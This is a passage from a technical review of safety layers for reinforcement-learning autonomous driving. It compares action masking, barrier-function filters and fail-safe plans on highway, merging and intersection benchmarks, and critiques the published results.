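Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested their policies on 5.1 hours of the highD recordings, cut into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. As in Wang's later tests, the ego vehicle replaced one recorded car and had to reach that car's final position. They compared two kinds of neural network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses only the current state, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which also retains information from earlier states.

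| Policy | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no mask | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| MLP, no mask | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM, with mask | 0% | 87.5% |
| MLP, with mask | 0% | 75.4% |

With the mask, the policies caused no collisions in training or testing, but they came to rely on it and crashed in about a quarter of the test scenarios when it was switched off. These figures exclude collisions that the ego vehicle didn't cause, such as a recorded car hitting it from behind.

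Masking lowered the share of goals reached by 7.5 percentage points for the LSTM and nearly 22 for the MLP. All four policies drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers, so slow driving doesn't explain the drop. Krasowski and colleagues point to dense traffic, where the predicted areas leave the ego vehicle little room. In a 12.5-second scenario, a lane change that the layer blocks for a few seconds may come too late to reach the goal. They suggest that the LSTM did better because its memory lets it estimate how other vehicles are accelerating.

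The human drivers sometimes kept less than the safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the unmasked policies did so more often, but the masked policies never did. The test provides less evidence about lane changes than the paper's subject suggests, because the recorded drivers changed lanes only about once in ten scenarios. Much of the time, the policy only had to follow its lane.

The mask also reduced the training needed from three million steps to one million. At the start of training, masked policies changed lanes about once per scenario instead of five times, so they wasted less experience on pointless manoeuvres. But each step took 5.46 seconds on average, compared with 0.112 seconds without the mask, so training took about 16 times as much computing time overall. Most of the extra time went into generating trajectories for every manoeuvre, instead of only the chosen one, and comparing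 them with the predicted traffic.

### Building a mask from barrier functions

A barrier function can provide a faster test. The layer checks whether the quadratic program for a manoeuvre has a solution, meaning a control that satisfies all of the program's barrier conditions at once. If there is no solution, the layer removes the manoeuvre from the list.

In the conflict described for highway filters, the limit for a slower leader required harder braking than the limit for a fast follower allowed. The filter has to relax one of these limits when both vehicles are in the car's own lane, but if they are in the neighbouring lane, the layer can mask the lane change instead.

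Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, use such a mask for several vehicles that learn together and share sensor data by radio. Each vehicle can keep its lane and speed, change left or right, brake, or choose one of several throttle levels. For a lane change, the program includes the nearest vehicles ahead, the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane, and connected vehicles moving into that lane from the other side. Including the latter, which it recognises from their shared action histories, prevents two vehicles from merging into the same gap. If no action passes, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

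The test is limited because the control that corresponds to the policy's manoeuvre appears only in the program's objective, not in its constraints. Whether a solution exists therefore depends on the lane and the surrounding vehicles, but not on the acceleration the policy commands. In the cruise-control example with γ = 0.5, the filter requires braking at 3.6 m/s² or harder, but a full-throttle command still passes the test because braking that hard solves the program. The mask can rule out a lane, but the remaining actions are safe only if the vehicle carries out the program's solution instead of the original command. The program as written also puts no limits on the controls, so a manoeuvre could pass by relying on more braking than the car can deliver.

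Zhang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics. In one scenario, an unconnected car ran a red light at an intersection, and in the other, it braked hard on a highway. They report that the shield, the cooperation between vehicles and the network that processes the shared data all helped raise the share of runs without collisions. The policies also trained under a constraint on their expected distance from other vehicles, so the mask was not the only protection.

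Checking every manoeuvre takes time, which Hegde and Bouroche see as a drawback of a related system from the same group. Their *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions* (October 2024) sets out a design in which the policy chooses freely and a barrier filter corrects the resulting controls. The version tested in their *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* uses a quadratic program for speed and a simple rule for steering. When the policy chooses a lane change, the safety layer applies the discrete barrier condition to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. If either check fails, the ego vehicle stays in its current lane, and it turns back if a check fails halfway across. This is action replacement, since the layer examines only the policy's chosen manoeuvre.

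In simulated merging with up to eight vehicles, policies with this layer had no crashes in 100 test runs. Without it, they averaged 6.3 crashes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. Adding the layer raised average speed from 27.7 to 28.4 m/s in light traffic and lowered it from 27.3 to 26.5 m/s in moderate traffic. The layer also kept every vehicle at least half a second behind the one ahead throughout training.

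These results are good, but they assume that every vehicle is connected and runs the same safety layer, and that messages arrive without delay or loss. Hegde and Bouroche left out denser traffic because it might not offer enough safe opportunities to change lanes. The layer also relies on a headway barrier that can require more braking than a car can deliver. Here, a vehicle closing in at 10 m/s would have to brake at 20 m/s² at the edge of the safe set. The program includes the vehicle's real limits but stays solvable by allowing violations at a penalty, so there is no proof that the layer prevents crashes, although none occurred in the tests.

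### Masks that only speed up learning

Many masks remove actions that are impossible, pointless or jerky, rather than actions that could cause a collision, so that the policy doesn't waste time trying them. The 2020 paper's rule against steering off the edge of the road partly serves this purpose.

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, masked large steering changes. Their policy chose from 11 steering positions between −0.5 and 0.5, where 1 is full lock, and two throttle settings. At each step, the mask allowed only positions within 0.2 of the current one. It did not account for other vehicles, so it could still allow a steering change that caused a collision.

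Even the benefit for learning was uncertain. Delavari and colleagues counted the training steps each policy needed to reach 60% of the highest reward that any of them achieved:

| Steering choices | Training steps (millions) |
|---|---|
| Change relative to the current position | 1.02 |
| Five fixed positions | 1.41 |
| All 11 positions | 1.88 |
| All 11 positions, masked | 2.75 |

The masked policy took almost 50% longer to learn than the one without a mask. In tests on straight routes, it completed every run, while the unmasked policy completed half. On routes with one turn, the masked policy completed only 25% of runs, while the unmasked policy completed 75%. These comparisons are rough because each route had only five runs. Still, the results show that a mask can slow learning, even though researchers often cite faster learning as a reason to use one.

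A safety mask must block every dangerous action, because its guarantee fails if it allows even one. Mistakes matter less in a mask used only to help learning, where allowing a useless action slows training slightly.

### Masking a continuous range

When the policy outputs any acceleration within a range, the layer can't set probabilities to zero one by one. It can, however, restrict the range. Suppose the car can accelerate at anything from −8 to +3 m/s² and the barrier condition allows at most 0.75 m/s². The policy outputs a number z between −1 and 1, which the program normally stretches over the full range. A continuous mask stretches it over the safe range from −8 to 0.75 instead:

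| Output z | Acceleration without a mask (m/s²) | After projection (m/s²) | After rescaling (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Projection turns all three outputs into the same acceleration, so the policy can't learn from their outcomes which was best. Rescaling keeps them distinct and leaves the whole safe range available, but the same output then means different things in different states. Delavari and colleagues avoided renumbering their steering positions because they expected shifting meanings to confuse the learner. Yet their fastest policy chose steering changes relative to the current position, so the same choice led to different steering angles. A policy can cope with this if its input includes the information it needs, which in their case was the current steering angle.

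The other method keeps the meaning of the policy's output and cuts off the unsafe part of the probability distribution. If the policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.9 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², only about 12.5% of the distribution lies below the limit of 0.75 m/s². The layer sets the density above the limit to zero and multiplies the rest by eight. As with discrete actions, PPO has to use the renormalised density for both the old and the new policy.

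Both methods are practical when the safe set is an interval whose ends the layer can compute quickly, as in cruise control. When steering and acceleration are controlled together, barrier constraints that are linear in the controls make the safe set a polygon. The layer can still rescale outputs to fit inside the polygon, but computing how much of a distribution's probability lies inside it usually takes numerical integration. The hardest case is a safe set in several pieces. If the ego vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or right but can't drive straight ahead, no single rescaled range can cover both sides without including the unsafe gap between them, so the designer has to add a discrete choice of side.

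Krasowski and colleagues note that their method extends to continuous actions if the program converts a sequence of them into a trajectory. Checking that trajectory shows whether the sequence is safe, which suits action replacement. Continuous masking requires a description of the whole safe set, which checking one trajectory at a time doesn't provide.

### Merging and highway driving since 2025

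Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, combine a safety layer with a limit on expected cost, which they set according to the traffic density and how much risk the passenger accepts. Before the vehicle carries out an action, a model predictive controller calculates where the action would take it, and the layer compares the result with the predicted positions of other vehicles. Three rules follow:

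- If moving left would cause a collision, slow down.
- If the vehicle has already merged, don't steer right, but carry on.
- If a car alongside blocks the merge, slow down instead of accelerating or holding speed.

The layer replaces the chosen action, although Li and colleagues describe this as masking. The second rule only prevents pointless steering. The other two rules substitute braking without checking whether it is safe, which it may not be when another vehicle is close behind.

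The theorem states that replacing an unsafe action lowers the expected future cost. The proof assumes that the replacement has a lower cost at the current step and at every later one, which is most of the conclusion. Even if the theorem holds, a lower expected cost doesn't rule out a collision. With the complete system, the collision rate over 400 runs was 0.3% in dense traffic and 0.5% in medium and light traffic. A version without the layer had the same rates.

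The layer reduced risky behaviour. Adding it to the cost-limited policy lowered the average cost in dense traffic from 0.23 to 0.02. This cost includes close calls and late merges as well as crashes. But in the same comparison, the collision rate rose from 0.3% to 1.0%. That is an increase from about one run with a collision to four, too few to tell whether the layer affected crashes.

The framework that Yan and colleagues published in June 2026 uses a true mask based on safe distances. The framework's four actions are speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lane. If the vehicle ahead is too close, the mask removes speeding up and holding speed. If the vehicle behind is too close, it removes slowing down. A lane change requires safe gaps ahead and behind in the new lane.

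The framework trains 11 DQNs instead of masking the values of a single network. One DQN can choose any of the four actions, four can choose from three actions each, and six from two. If the mask rejects the first network's choice, the framework uses the network that lacks that action. If the mask rejects the second choice too, the framework uses the network that lacks both rejected actions. A reward machine, which switches between reward rules as the driving situation changes, rewards speed only while the vehicle keeps the safe distances.

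The mask always leaves at least one action, but that action may be unsafe. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked, the only action left is to hold speed. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 5 m behind a car travelling at 5 m/s. Holding speed leads to a collision after one second, yet the mask rules out braking because of the car behind. Wang's filter handles this conflict better by giving priority to the vehicle ahead. Yan and colleagues do not prove that an allowed action leads to a state with another safe action, so their evidence for safety is experimental.

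The tests used the CARLA simulator. In ordinary traffic, the new framework caused no collisions on two-lane or multi-lane roads, or when merging or exiting. The rebuilt 2018 method also had none in two-lane traffic or when merging, and it completed 99.7% of exit runs without a collision. The new framework's main advantage in ordinary traffic was that it took the exit successfully in 80% of runs, compared with 42% for the 2018 method.

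The differences in safety were much larger in adversarial tests, where cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way in when the ego vehicle came near:

| Method | Two-lane runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| DQN without a safety check | 5.0% |
| Rebuilt 2018 method | 38.0% |
| Rebuilt 2018 method with the new lane mapping | 87.5% |
| Full 2026 framework | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement over the 2018 method came with the lane mapping, and less came with the additional networks. One mapping rule counts a car close to the lane marking as being in both lanes, so the check responds while the car is still cutting in. The layer's method of assigning vehicles to lanes can therefore matter more than how the policy learns.

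On multi-lane roads, the framework still collided in 13.4% of adversarial runs. Some of these collisions may fall outside legal safety, because the other cars forced their way in, but Yan and colleagues don't separate them by fault. The ego vehicle also drove at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is slow for a highway, and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. The program read the other cars' exact positions from the simulator. At 30 m/s, braking distances would be nine times as long as at 10 m/s, and the same mask would leave far fewer gaps to move into.

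## Crossing intersections safely

Highway safety checks rely mainly on following distances, but these are little help when a car approaches from the side. Such a car can collide with the ego vehicle only if both are in the same small area at the same time.

Stopping is also less reliable as a fail-safe manoeuvre. A vehicle that stops in its own lane is usually safe, but one that stops in the middle of a junction is in the path of cross traffic. A safety check that assumes other drivers will respect right of way fails when someone doesn't yield. Without that assumption, it has to allow for every driver going first. A building or a parked van can also hide an approaching car until it is seconds away.

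*Beyond Safety Filtering (2026)*, which turns barrier values into training rewards, notes that barrier-function filters become computationally hard to scale when many vehicles at an intersection constrain one another.

### Conflict zones and two ways to stay out of them

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends the earlier mask for highway lane changes to intersections by adding a check on conflict zones, the areas that two routes share.

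The policy chooses from 64 actions. One is a fail-safe manoeuvre, and the other 63 combine one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next intersection and one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s². A planner turns each combination into a trajectory for the next 0.4 seconds, and the safety layer adds one of two fail-safe endings. The vehicle either brakes fully to a standstill, or accelerates as hard as it can until it has left the intersection and then brakes. The second ending lets a vehicle cross safely when it can no longer stop before the intersection.

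The layer tests each trajectory and its ending in two parts. The lane check requires a safe distance to the vehicle ahead throughout. For a lane change, it also considers the vehicles in the new lane. The intersection check has four steps:

1. For each vehicle within 50 m, it finds the lanes that the vehicle could still take. Wherever these overlap the ego vehicle's lane, there is a conflict zone.
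2. It uses the set-based prediction tool SPOT to compute when the other vehicle could first reach the zone.
3. It treats the zone as occupied from that moment on, with no end time.
4. It accepts the trajectory only if the ego vehicle stays out of the zone from then on. The ego vehicle must therefore either never enter or leave in time.

The mask allows an action only if both checks accept it with the same ending. If a queue has formed on the far side of the junction, the ego vehicle might clear the conflict zone in time by accelerating, but it would then have no room to stop behind the queue, so the lane check rejects accelerating.

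If no new action passes, the vehicle carries out the ending that the layer last verified, which is still safe under the same assumptions. Once a crossing car has driven through, the zone no longer lies on any lane that car can take, and the ego vehicle may go.

### One crossing in numbers

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight towards a junction at 8 m/s, and the conflict zone begins 6 m ahead of its front bumper. The zone is 5 m long and the ego vehicle is 4.5 m long, so the vehicle must travel 15.5 m to clear the zone completely. Another car is approaching from the right at 8 m/s and is 17.5 m from the zone.

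Let both vehicles brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 4 m/s². (Krasowski and colleagues use 8 m/s² for both, but this would take a car from standstill to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds. A fail-safe ending that the ego vehicle can't carry out gives no protection.) If the other car accelerates fully, it reaches the zone after 1.57 seconds. The ego vehicle must stop within 6 m or be clear of the zone by then:

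| Acceleration for the next 0.4 s (m/s²) | Distance to standstill if it then brakes (m) | Time to clear the zone if it then accelerates (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 9.3 | 1.43 | Safe by leaving |
| +2 | 8.2 | 1.50 | Safe by leaving |
| +1 | 7.7 | 1.54 | Safe by leaving |
| 0 | 7.2 | 1.59 | Rejected |
| −1 | 6.7 | 1.63 | Rejected |
| −2 | 6.3 | 1.68 | Rejected |
| −4 | 5.4 | 1.78 | Safe by stopping |

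The vehicle can safely speed up or brake hard, but any acceleration in between leaves it too fast to stop and too slow to clear the intersection. A filter that looked for the closest safe acceleration would therefore have to search a safe set made of two separate parts.

The check is cautious. In this example, if both vehicles held their speed, the ego vehicle would be clear after 1.94 seconds and the other car would arrive after 2.19. The layer still rejects the crossing because the other driver might accelerate.

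### Results at recorded intersections

Krasowski and colleagues tested the method on inD, a collection of drone recordings from four junctions in Aachen, Germany. They used the four-way intersections at Bendplatz and Frankenburg and the T-junction at Heckstraße. As in the highway tests, the ego vehicle replaced one recorded car and had to reach that car's final position. They trained the agent with PPO on 70% of the roughly 4,800 scenarios and tested it on the rest.

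To see what each check contributes, they also trained policies with only one of them. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the ego vehicle reached its goal, with the share in which it caused a collision in brackets:

| Safety check | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
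| Intersection only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

With both checks, the ego vehicle caused no collisions in training or testing, but it reached its goal in only 25–30% of the test scenarios. Without them, it reached its goal in 44–75% of scenarios and caused collisions in 1.4–7.2%.

The lane check alone raised the share of goals reached by about 10 percentage points at the two four-way intersections and lowered it slightly at the T-junction. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the policy learns better from a smaller set of safer actions. The intersection check therefore caused most of the lost progress. Adding it to the lane check lowered the share by 29 to 46 points, more than using it alone did. One likely reason is that the same ending has to pass both checks, which rules out many actions that would pass each check separately.

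They attribute the low rate to conservative settings and expect traffic rules to help. For example, an ego vehicle standing 2 m before a conflict zone, with the same dimensions and acceleration as above, needs 2.4 seconds to get across. Another driver who has stopped 2 m from the zone to let it pass could reach the zone in one second by accelerating fully, so the layer keeps the ego vehicle waiting for as long as the other driver waits. Two vehicles with this layer could block each other indefinitely.

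The tests also left out much of what makes real junctions difficult. They included no pedestrians, cyclists or blocked views, and the layer received every vehicle's exact position and speed. Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios that began in a state the layer couldn't verify as safe, and those in which a vehicle suddenly appeared close to the ego vehicle at the start. They also dropped the fourth, more complex junction, at Neuköllner Straße, because the layer didn't account for signs and traffic lights and the ego vehicle mostly stopped there. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) has since reported no collisions with a barrier filter on maps of that junction and a roundabout, though every vehicle has to share its position and route.

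### Masking by predicted position

A safety layer can allow more actions if it ignores possible but very unlikely behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) did this for a left turn at a T-junction without signs. Its DQN could wait or set off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s².

For each acceleration, the program predicts the whole turn. It assumes every other car keeps its current speed, and it adds a margin around each car's predicted position. The margin starts at 2 m and grows with time, because a driver who brakes or accelerates gets further from the predicted position. Isele and colleagues fitted this growth to measured prediction errors, aiming to cover six standard deviations. If the ego vehicle's predicted area overlaps another car's at any moment, the mask removes that acceleration, and if no accelerations remain, the vehicle waits.

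There were no collisions in 20,000 simulated training runs. The policy could still learn to choose among the actions the mask allowed. One version, rewarded for keeping its distance, often let a car pass first when traffic was light but took the first safe gap when traffic was dense. A fixed rule with a larger margin did much worse. The learned policy was also tried on a real vehicle in Mountain View, California, but no collision rate is given for that test.

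The safety that the margin guarantees depends on how the errors are distributed. Isele and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which states that for any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of an error of at least k standard deviations is at most 1/k². They halve this bound because only errors in one direction are dangerous, which gives 1/72, or 1.4%, for six standard deviations. Halving is valid only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Otherwise, the bound for one direction is 1/(1 + k²), or 2.7%. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance would be about one in a billion. Isele and colleagues avoid that assumption because they consider the largest error over the whole turn, which is not normally distributed even if each error is.

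Isele and colleagues then tighten the bound by assuming that other drivers also try to avoid a crash. In their example, errors have a standard deviation of 5 m, made up of 4 m from deliberate control and 3 m from random noise. A margin of three standard deviations is 15 m. If the other driver also moves 8 m out of the way, a crash would require 23 m of noise, or about 7.7 of the noise's own standard deviations. This lowers the bound from 5.6% to 0.85% per car. The tighter bound applies only to drivers who cooperate, which the worst-case check doesn't require, and Isele and colleagues state that their method assumes nobody is adversarial.

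### Masking by the probability of a safe crossing

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, calculate the risk of each action directly. Their ego vehicle turns left at an intersection without signals, where it may meet a car and a pedestrian. It chooses between accelerating at 2 m/s², holding its speed, and braking at 2 or 4 m/s².

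Before training, they divide positions into steps of 2 m, and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s. A program called a model checker then computes P(s, a), the highest possible probability of reaching the goal without a collision after taking action a in state s. It starts with 1 for states at the goal and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies

P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The probabilities Pr come from a model of how drivers and pedestrians behave. The mask keeps every action with P(s, a) above 0.9999, and a DQN learns to choose among them. If there are none, the vehicle takes the safest action available.

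In 10,000 simulated runs with both a car and a pedestrian, the results were:

| Policy | Collisions | Average time steps to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| DQN with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice from the mask | 0% | 87.3 |
| DQN with the mask | 0% | 28.5 |

With the mask, the DQN took about 28% longer but had no collisions. When it only had to avoid a pedestrian, the masked policy was faster than the unmasked one. Tuning the collision penalty could not replace the mask. When the penalty was five times the reward for crossing, the unmasked DQN stayed where it was.

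The mask limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole crossing, so Bouton and colleagues' claim that it guarantees the trained policy the chosen level of safety is too strong. P(s, a) is calculated as if the vehicle takes the safest action at every later step, but the learned policy takes whichever permitted action has the highest Q-value. Each decision can therefore add up to another 0.01% of risk, and over 28 decisions the total could reach nearly 0.3%. Limiting the risk of the whole crossing would require a risk budget that the vehicle gradually uses up.

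Completing 10,000 simulations without a collision doesn't establish that the true collision rate is below 0.01%, because a rate of exactly 0.01% would still give that result 37% of the time. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more runs might produce collisions. The risk calculation also assumes that the ego vehicle knows which way the other car will turn, and that drivers follow simple rules with small random changes in acceleration. If a driver behaves differently, the true risk can be much higher than the calculated one.

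### Busy junctions and imperfect sensors

The table of probabilities grows quickly with each additional road user. In the follow-up study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019), it covers about 23 million states for one car and one pedestrian. The study therefore splits a busy junction into small scenes, each with one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. For each action, the layer looks up the probability of success in every scene and uses the lowest.

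Checking each road user in a separate scene and using the lowest probability of success keeps the calculation manageable but weakens the guarantee, because the risks add up. If each of ten scenes carries a separate risk of 0.01%, the total risk can approach 0.1%, even though the lowest probability of success is still 99.99%. The safest next action can also differ between scenes. For example, the vehicle may need to brake for a pedestrian ahead but accelerate to avoid a car coming from the side.

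The follow-up study adds blocked views and unreliable sensors. Position and speed measurements have standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, and the sensors miss a visible road user 10% of the time. Five neural networks, each trained on different data, estimate where road users are, including cars behind obstacles. The longer an area stays hidden, the higher the estimated probability that it contains a car, because new cars keep appearing in the simulation. The layer also always accounts for one extra unseen car and one extra unseen pedestrian.

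The masked policies had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. At the busiest junction, with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, the masked DQN crossed about twice as fast as the hand-written rules. This is a much better balance of safety and speed than the worst-case check achieved on the inD recordings. But the simulated traffic was easier because the drivers followed the model and yielded to the ego vehicle when they should have, whereas recorded cars can't react. The probabilities also came from a model in which the ego vehicle sees everything. Averaging them over the networks' estimates amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears at the next step, which makes the results too optimistic when a car stays hidden.

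### Hidden cars and needless interventions

A worst-case check can handle a blocked view by assuming that a car is coming. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, place an imaginary car at the nearest hidden point of each crossing lane, driving at the highest speed considered. For visible cars, they assume measurement errors of up to three standard deviations and full acceleration towards the conflict zone.

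An action passes if, after the next 0.3 seconds, the ego vehicle could still either stop before the conflict zone or leave it before any other road user arrives, with a small margin for both. Suppose the ego vehicle needs 2.4 seconds to cross from standstill, as before, and must leave a margin of 0.5 seconds. If cross traffic may drive at 50 km/h, the vehicle must see about 40 m along the road before it can go. If a hedge hides everything beyond 20 m, it must creep forward first.

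A safety layer intervenes often if the policy doesn't account for it, and each intervention causes an uncomfortable jolt. Kamran and colleagues therefore give the policy a reward of 1 for crossing and −1 whenever the layer intervenes. An ordinary DQN trained with this reward became very cautious. It estimates only the average outcome of each action, so it can't distinguish a reliable action from a risky one with the same average.

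One approach is to learn the whole distribution of outcomes for each action and rank actions by the average of their worst outcomes, for example the worst 20%. A smaller share makes the policy more cautious, and a larger one bolder. The share can be changed after training, so the same network can adapt to heavy traffic or poor visibility.

They measured the cost of interventions from jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by adding up the squared jerk of all emergency actions and averaging over the test runs. With perfect sensors and mostly uncooperative drivers, the results were:

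| Policy | Crossing time (s) | Cost of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: always take the fastest safe action | 7.7 | 83.6 |
| DQN | 20.0 | 10.8 |
| Distribution-based, fastest setting | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Distribution-based, most comfortable setting | 11.7 | 10.0 |

At its most comfortable setting, the new method needed slightly less intervention than the DQN and crossed in just over half the time. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because Kamran and colleagues tried ten settings on the test scenarios and reported the best ones. None of the policies had a collision, which is expected because the safety check covers the worst case under its assumptions, and those assumptions held in the simulation. For example, simulated sensor errors never exceeded three standard deviations.

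The safety layer alone prevented collisions, so the learned policy could improve comfort and, to some extent, progress without weakening the guarantee. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, pursue the same aim when the vehicle's view is blocked. Their planner works out where hidden road users could be and accounts for what the vehicle will see or rule out as it moves forward. In a simulated scenario, this made the planner less cautious while still guaranteeing collision avoidance.

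### Trading certainty for progress

Other recent methods provide a weaker safety guarantee so that the vehicle can make more progress. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, let the policy bypass its safety filter when the policy seems reliable. Several neural networks estimate the outcome of each action. If their estimates differ, the policy probably has little experience of the situation. If each network predicts a wide range of outcomes, the traffic is hard to predict. The method combines these two signals into one measure of uncertainty.

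High uncertainty tightens the constraint in a high-order barrier filter and raises the threshold for using the policy's original action. The vehicle carries out that action only if a large enough share of the networks give it a higher score than the filtered one. For instance, when uncertainty is higher than in 80% of past situations, more than 80% of the networks must give the original action a higher score.

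Yu and colleagues tested left turns, right turns and straight crossings in highway-env, with 200 runs of each. A run counted as frozen if it took more than 20 seconds:

| Method | Success | Collision | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learned policy | 84.5% | 14.7% | 3.0% |
| New policy without a filter | 89.5% | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| New policy, every action filtered | 73.3% | 2.8% | 27.8% |
| New policy, filter used according to uncertainty | 93.2% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

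Filtering every action froze the vehicle in more than a quarter of runs, and in almost half of the straight crossings. Selective filtering nearly eliminated the freezing but had about five more collisions in 600 runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, even the vehicle that filtered every action crashed, so the filter never guaranteed safety. The barrier is the distance to nearby vehicles, but its rate of change includes only the ego vehicle's motion, even though a crossing car's motion also determines whether the two collide. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter covers only a single step, ignores changes in the other vehicles' states, and may fail when steering and braking are limited. A filter that models the danger incorrectly can therefore make a vehicle freeze in many runs and still let it crash in others.

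Without any filter, the vehicle may keep moving but crash more often. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a policy with separate limits on the expected cost of each kind of risk and gave the most urgent risk the most weight. In its CARLA test, a cyclist might run a red light while one car followed 1 m behind the ego vehicle and another drove alongside. The policy collided in 9 of 100 runs, compared with 44% for ordinary PPO. This is a large improvement in a deliberately hostile scenario, but the collision rate is still far too high for real roads.

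Legal safety allows the layer to assume that other drivers respect right of way, which would let the ego vehicle go when someone stops for it. The layer could drop this assumption for any driver who visibly fails to yield, as SPOT does with other rules, but at a junction the violation may become visible very late. A car approaching at 10 m/s can stop within about 6 m if it brakes at 8 m/s², so the layer can't be certain that the driver won't yield until the car is about 0.6 seconds from the conflict zone. If the ego vehicle has already entered, it may have no way to avoid a crash, even though the other driver would be to blame.

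## What to do when no action passes the check

A car keeps moving even when its safety layer has rejected every action, so the layer needs a rule for what to do next. This situation arises when an action mask leaves no action to choose from or when a barrier filter's quadratic program has no solution. The right response depends on why no action passed the check.

### How the safe options run out

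Another driver may break a rule that the layer relies on. Suppose the illegal cut-in from before happens without a reaction delay: the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a car doing 20 m/s moves in 15 m ahead. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the stopping-distance barrier is h = 15 + 400/16 − 900/16 ≈ −16 m. The other driver has put the ego vehicle outside the safe set, and it can't get back within a single step.

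A barrier can also require more braking than the vehicle can produce, like the gap barrier for cruise control that required a deceleration of 15 m/s². Or two limits may conflict, for instance when a slow vehicle ahead makes braking necessary but a fast vehicle behind makes braking unsafe.

Finally, the check may be so conservative that it rejects safe actions. Wang and Althoff point out that this can happen in their layer because it removes part of the safe set.

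A plan that passed the check earlier is still safe if the check was too cautious, but the proof of its safety no longer holds if another driver has broken a rule.

### Carrying out the last verified plan

Many safety layers approve an action only if a fail-safe manoeuvre can follow it, and they store that manoeuvre. If no action passes the check at the next step, the vehicle carries out the stored manoeuvre. This is still safe because the original check covered everything that other road users could legally do in the meantime. The hard guarantee therefore remains valid as long as the assumptions hold.

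Wang and Althoff's layer plans two seconds ahead and replans every 0.4 seconds. When replanning fails, the vehicle follows the remaining 1.6 seconds of the old plan while the layer keeps trying to compute a new one. The layer switches to an emergency rule only when the old plan runs out.

This order works badly after an illegal cut-in. If the stored plan is to hold 30 m/s, the ego vehicle closes the 15 m gap in 1.5 seconds and hits the other car just before the plan ends, even if that car never brakes. Immediate full braking would have left almost 9 m between them. The layer should therefore check the stored plan against the latest prediction and respond to the emergency at once if the plan fails. Wang and Althoff don't describe such a check.

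### Relaxing the constraint

Wang's barrier filter still solves the same kind of optimization problem, but with weaker conditions. It relaxes the limit for the car behind and lets the vehicle recover more slowly from limits it has already violated.

Outside the safe set, γ rises from its usual 3 per second to 1/Δt, or 25 per second, which requires the vehicle to return within one step of 0.04 seconds. After the cut-in, this would take braking at 116 m/s². The relaxed program therefore treats γ as another unknown and minimises

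½‖u − u_π‖² + ½(1/Δt − γ)²,

where u is the control and u_π the policy's proposal. The last term favours a fast recovery.

Suppose the ego vehicle enters a 100 km/h zone at 130 km/h, and the policy proposes holding that speed. The original condition requires braking at more than 200 m/s². The relaxed program chooses γ ≈ 0.35 and brakes at about 3 m/s², although the vehicle could brake at 8 m/s². Wang describes the method as restoring safety as soon as possible, but the objective also rewards staying close to the policy's action, so the vehicle can recover more slowly than it is able to.

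After the cut-in, h is negative, so any positive γ would require more than full braking. The program therefore sets γ to zero, and the vehicle brakes fully. If the other car holds its speed, this restores the safe distance in 0.8 seconds. If the other car also brakes fully, they collide after 1.5 seconds at a relative speed of 36 km/h. Relaxation makes the program solvable, but it can't guarantee that the vehicle restores the safe distance before a collision.

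### When braking hard is the wrong response

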